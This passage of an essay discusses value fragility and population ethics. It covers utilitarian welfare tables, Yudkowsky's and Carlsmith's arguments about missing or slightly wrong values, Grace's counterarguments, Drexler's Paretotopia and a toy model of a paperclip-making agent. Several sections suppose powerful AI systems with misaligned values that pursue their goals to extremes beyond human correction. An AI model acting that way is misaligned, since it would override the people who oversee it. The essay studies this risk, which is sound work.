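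Suppose 4 billion people share 100 billion units of resources equally. A person with r units has a welfare of √r − 1, where zero means a life barely worth living. Everyone gets 25 units and has a welfare of 4, for a total of 16 billion. Both kinds of utilitarian would support a reform that raises everyone's welfare to 5 and the total to 20 billion, but they disagree once the society can choose its population.

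| Population (billions) | Resources per person | Welfare per person | Total welfare (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Average utilitarians prefer the population of 1 billion, and total utilitarians prefer 25 billion people whose lives are much worse. On a *critical-level* view, only welfare above some positive level counts in favour of adding a person. If that level is 1, the best population is 6.25 billion.

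More resources make the disagreement worse. In the example, the average utilitarians' choice yields 36 per cent of the greatest possible total. With 10,000 times the resources, and still 1 billion people, it would yield only 0.4 per cent. This fits the prediction that values separate further as capability grows. But the percentage falls gradually once resources exceed 4 billion units, so the calculation contains no threshold that must lie in the future.

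Couples and governments already influence how many people exist, but they do so slowly and seldom to maximise total or average wellbeing. Someone who could copy digital minds might multiply a population a thousandfold before anyone had settled whether to maximise the total or the average.

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, describes a similar disagreement about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only the quality of experience matters. Other philosophers also value goods such as knowledge and friendship, and still others think that what matters is getting what one wants. All of them would give a poor family money, schooling and medicine. But a civilisation that could design minds might fill its worlds with beings in constant bliss who had no friends and knew nothing. Hedonists could consider that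 close to ideal, while people who value friendship and knowledge could consider it an almost complete waste.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call today's agreement among human values a contingent fact about the world. The agreement is also only rough, since people already turn down options that would harm their family or their sense of purpose, even when they expect those options to make them happier.

### Values with a part missing

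In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human values in detail. People who disagree about welfare can at least argue and compromise, but he worries about a future in which nobody with power cares about a particular good at all.

Yudkowsky imagines powerful minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without the human dislike of repetition finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A third makes real discoveries, but no conscious being exists to enjoy them. "A single blow and all value shatters," he writes, though he adds that not every omission would do so much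 damage.

Yudkowsky thinks that not every intelligent mind would get bored. A mind that wants the best result has a reason to explore only while it expects to find something better. After that, it should repeat the best option it has found. Someone with this attitude would stop trying new restaurants after finding the best one in town, whereas many people would keep trying them for variety.

He also explains that the loss would be permanent because only minds that value variety have a reason to restore it. If those minds lose control of the future, nobody able to restore variety will want to. This is a better argument for a threshold than the thought experiments are. In past cases, people who missed a good could complain, sue, change the law or go back to the old way. They could do none of this against an agent powerful enough to ignore them. On this argument, the threshold depends on who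 has control as much as on what technology can do.

### Values that are slightly wrong

Carlsmith is concerned with getting values slightly wrong, a subtler mistake than leaving one out entirely. Slightly wrong values may lead to much the same acts as the right ones until strong optimisation breaks the correlation between them. If that correlation fails completely, the future that scores highest on the wrong values is no better, by the right ones, than a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worth about nothing.

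Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive. As with the hypothetical pastimes that worked like drugs, it holds only if the errors can be enormous and the futures where they are largest are no better than average by the right values.

The argument also applies to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of a perfect experience, or life in an experience machine, so by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures are worthless too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would use unlimited power to fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians read the same blogs and think in much the same way, but they want only to prevent suffering, so they would use that power to empty the universe. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which kind of pleasure to produce.

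Someone who took this reasoning far enough would trust nobody else with the future, not even their own later self, since a book or a love affair might change what they wanted. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion. He thinks many people would do far better with the future than the stock example of a misaligned AI that turns everything into paperclips. He also suggests that if differences in values between humans turn out not to be ruinous, that may indicate how much similar differences between humans and AIs would matter.

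### A product of many factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a single flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future, because a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If six factors, each between 0 and 1, have the values 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is 0.021. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe chronic pain.

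In their simplest model, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average value is about 0.03, three-quarters of futures fall below 0.034, and one in a thousand exceeds 0.48. Each additional factor halves the expected value, which is 1/2ᴺ for N factors.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the expected value would be 1/6 instead of 1/32. If they were independent but never fell below 0.8, it would be about 0.59. Health, schooling and income rise together across countries because they have common causes and because people want all of them. If the same remained true of whatever makes a future good, the simple model's estimate would be much too low.

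MacAskill and Moorhouse would reply that many of the factors are moral choices that prosperity doesn't settle. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who have ended war and restored nature. This society could still treat digital minds as property, even if they turned out to matter morally. It could also decide wrongly how many people should exist. Few of its citizens might notice these mistakes, and the rest would have no reason to correct them.

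But they also think the world is in a moral catastrophe today, and that people with very different moral views could agree on this while disagreeing about what the catastrophe is. Opponents of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and others can point to the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on farms. If things people already value have gone so badly wrong at present levels of wealth and technology, a large failure doesn't require capabilities we have not yet reached.

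People can reach a rare outcome by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The model describes futures in which nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to find the best outcome, so it doesn't show how likely people are to make that effort or to succeed.

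### Learned values and small errors

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) thinks that Yudkowsky expects the wrong kind of error. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A system that learns from many examples makes different mistakes. Computer-generated portraits, for example, almost never lack a nose.

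She challenges her opponents to describe a goal close enough to human values that a system would learn it from plenty of data, yet bad enough to cause a disaster. She asks, for example, whether it would be a catastrophe if an AI cared slightly more about satisfaction, relative to joy, than it should.

Grace also argues that human values cover a region rather than a single point. People would probably still differ after careful reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future shaped by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other human. So developers only have to get an AI's values close enough, not exactly right, and Grace says nobody knows how close that is.

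The comparison with portraits depends on how a system uses what it has learned. A portrait generator produces typical faces, which is a different task from searching for the image that a recognition program scores as most face-like. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran this kind of search for various objects and found images that meant nothing to people but that the program identified as those objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. A learned set of values could likewise score millions of ordinary futures accurately and still give its highest score to a terrible one.

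Grace also replies that useful systems may not search so hard. She imagines a thermostat that builds a mining empire to pay for better equipment to keep a room at 68 degrees, which nobody would want to buy. If extreme optimisation turns small errors into disasters, customers have a reason to prefer systems that pursue their goals less zealously, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. She concedes that customers may still choose systems that are too zealous, because some of the harm falls on other people.

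Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already addresses her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. They also think current alignment methods are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. Grace's reassurance requires that training produces roughly the intended values and that systems with those values don't pursue them to extremes. Her opponents need only one of these conditions to fail, but it must fail in a system too powerful for anyone to correct.

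### A thousand times as much to share

Greater capability also gives people more to share, which could make conflicts between goods easier to resolve. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) thinks advanced AI could make possible enormous changes that are roughly Pareto improvements, meaning that they make someone better off and nobody worse off. He calls such a future "Paretotopia".

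Suppose two countries each start with half of the world's resources, and every tenfold increase in a country's resources is worth 1 point to it. (This scale is logarithmic, so each additional unit of resources is worth less than the last.) The table gives each country's gain or loss from its starting position.

| Share of the new total | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
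| 90% | 0.43 | 3.26 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 3.00 |
| 10% | −0.52 | 2.30 |

When the total grows by half, a country that takes 90 per cent benefits more than twice as much as it would from an equal share, and the other country ends up worse off than before. When the total grows a thousandfold, taking 90 per cent brings only about 9 per cent more benefit than an equal share, and the other country still ends up with 200 times what it had. If a failed attempt to seize 90 per cent would leave both countries where they started, the attempt is worth making in the first case if the chance of failure is below about 59 per cent, and in the second only if it is below 8 per cent. If failure meant a devastating war, the attempt would be even less attractive.

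However, the difference between 90 per cent and an equal share is about 0.26 points in both columns. It looks small in the second column only because both countries gain so much anyway. Drexler discusses this difficulty in a 2024 article with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. On a logarithmic scale, doubling 100 million dollars is worth as much as doubling 100,000 dollars, but most people would care far more about doubling the smaller sum. His argument therefore works only if decision-makers treat the whole expansion as a single choice and judge it from their current position. If they became rich gradually, they might fight over each new division as fiercely as ever.

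The same reasoning can apply to goods that compete for resources. With greater wealth, a society could have both larger cities and larger forests. But a forest gets a share only if somebody with power wants forests, whereas Drexler's countries get one because each can defend its own interests.

Some goods don't become easier to share as wealth grows. Only one person can be the richest or the first to prove a theorem. Drexler accepts that the desire for status limits his argument, and that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He also assumes countries could be secure against richer neighbours, which he thinks is technically possible but says needs more study.

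### Goods that need few resources

*On the fragility of values* suggests that a world run by an agent with a mixture of human values and some other goal could still be good, even if the agent cared only a little about the human values, provided that satisfying them took very little away from the other goal.

For example, suppose an agent has R units of resources. It spends x of them on human flourishing and turns the rest into paperclips, one for each unit. It wants to maximise

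h ln x + (R − x),

where h measures how much it cares about flourishing. The first units spent on people do a great deal of good and later ones do less. The agent stops when another unit would add as much to its goal as a paperclip, which happens when x = h. If humanity now uses 1 unit and h is 1,000, people end up with 1,000 times what they have today, however large R is. If training got h wrong by half, they would still have 500 times as much. If h were zero, they would get nothing.

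In this example, Yudkowsky is right about a missing value and Grace is right about a slightly wrong one. But Grace is right only if the agent cares about flourishing itself, rather than an imitation that takes fewer resources, and if the weight h is large enough to cover what people need.

Even then, some people, such as total utilitarians, would regard the result as a disaster, because they think value is proportional to the resources put to good use. To them, 1,000 units out of trillions is almost nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that, on this view, an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, because people could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies.

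Value might instead have an upper limit. Suppose g star systems full of good things are worth g/(1 + g), so that one is worth half of the maximum and 99 are worth 99 per cent of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this view may not be as easy to satisfy as it looks. If bad things count separately on the same scale, one star system of misery subtracts a half, so a civilisation of 10²² flourishing star systems would lose half its value if it also contained a single miserable one. Subtracting bad from good before applying the formula avoids this, but has another odd result. A million galaxies of misery, balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, would have a total value of zero, and adding one happy star system would raise the total to half of the maximum.

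The *Better Futures* essays conclude that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy. But they score a future by how much of the best feasible future's value it achieves, and a future with a very low score could still be a wonderful place to live. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a contributor to the series warns against imagining such futures as barren, since our own world without its suffering might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. People in that world could have health, pleasure, children, knowledge and company all at once.
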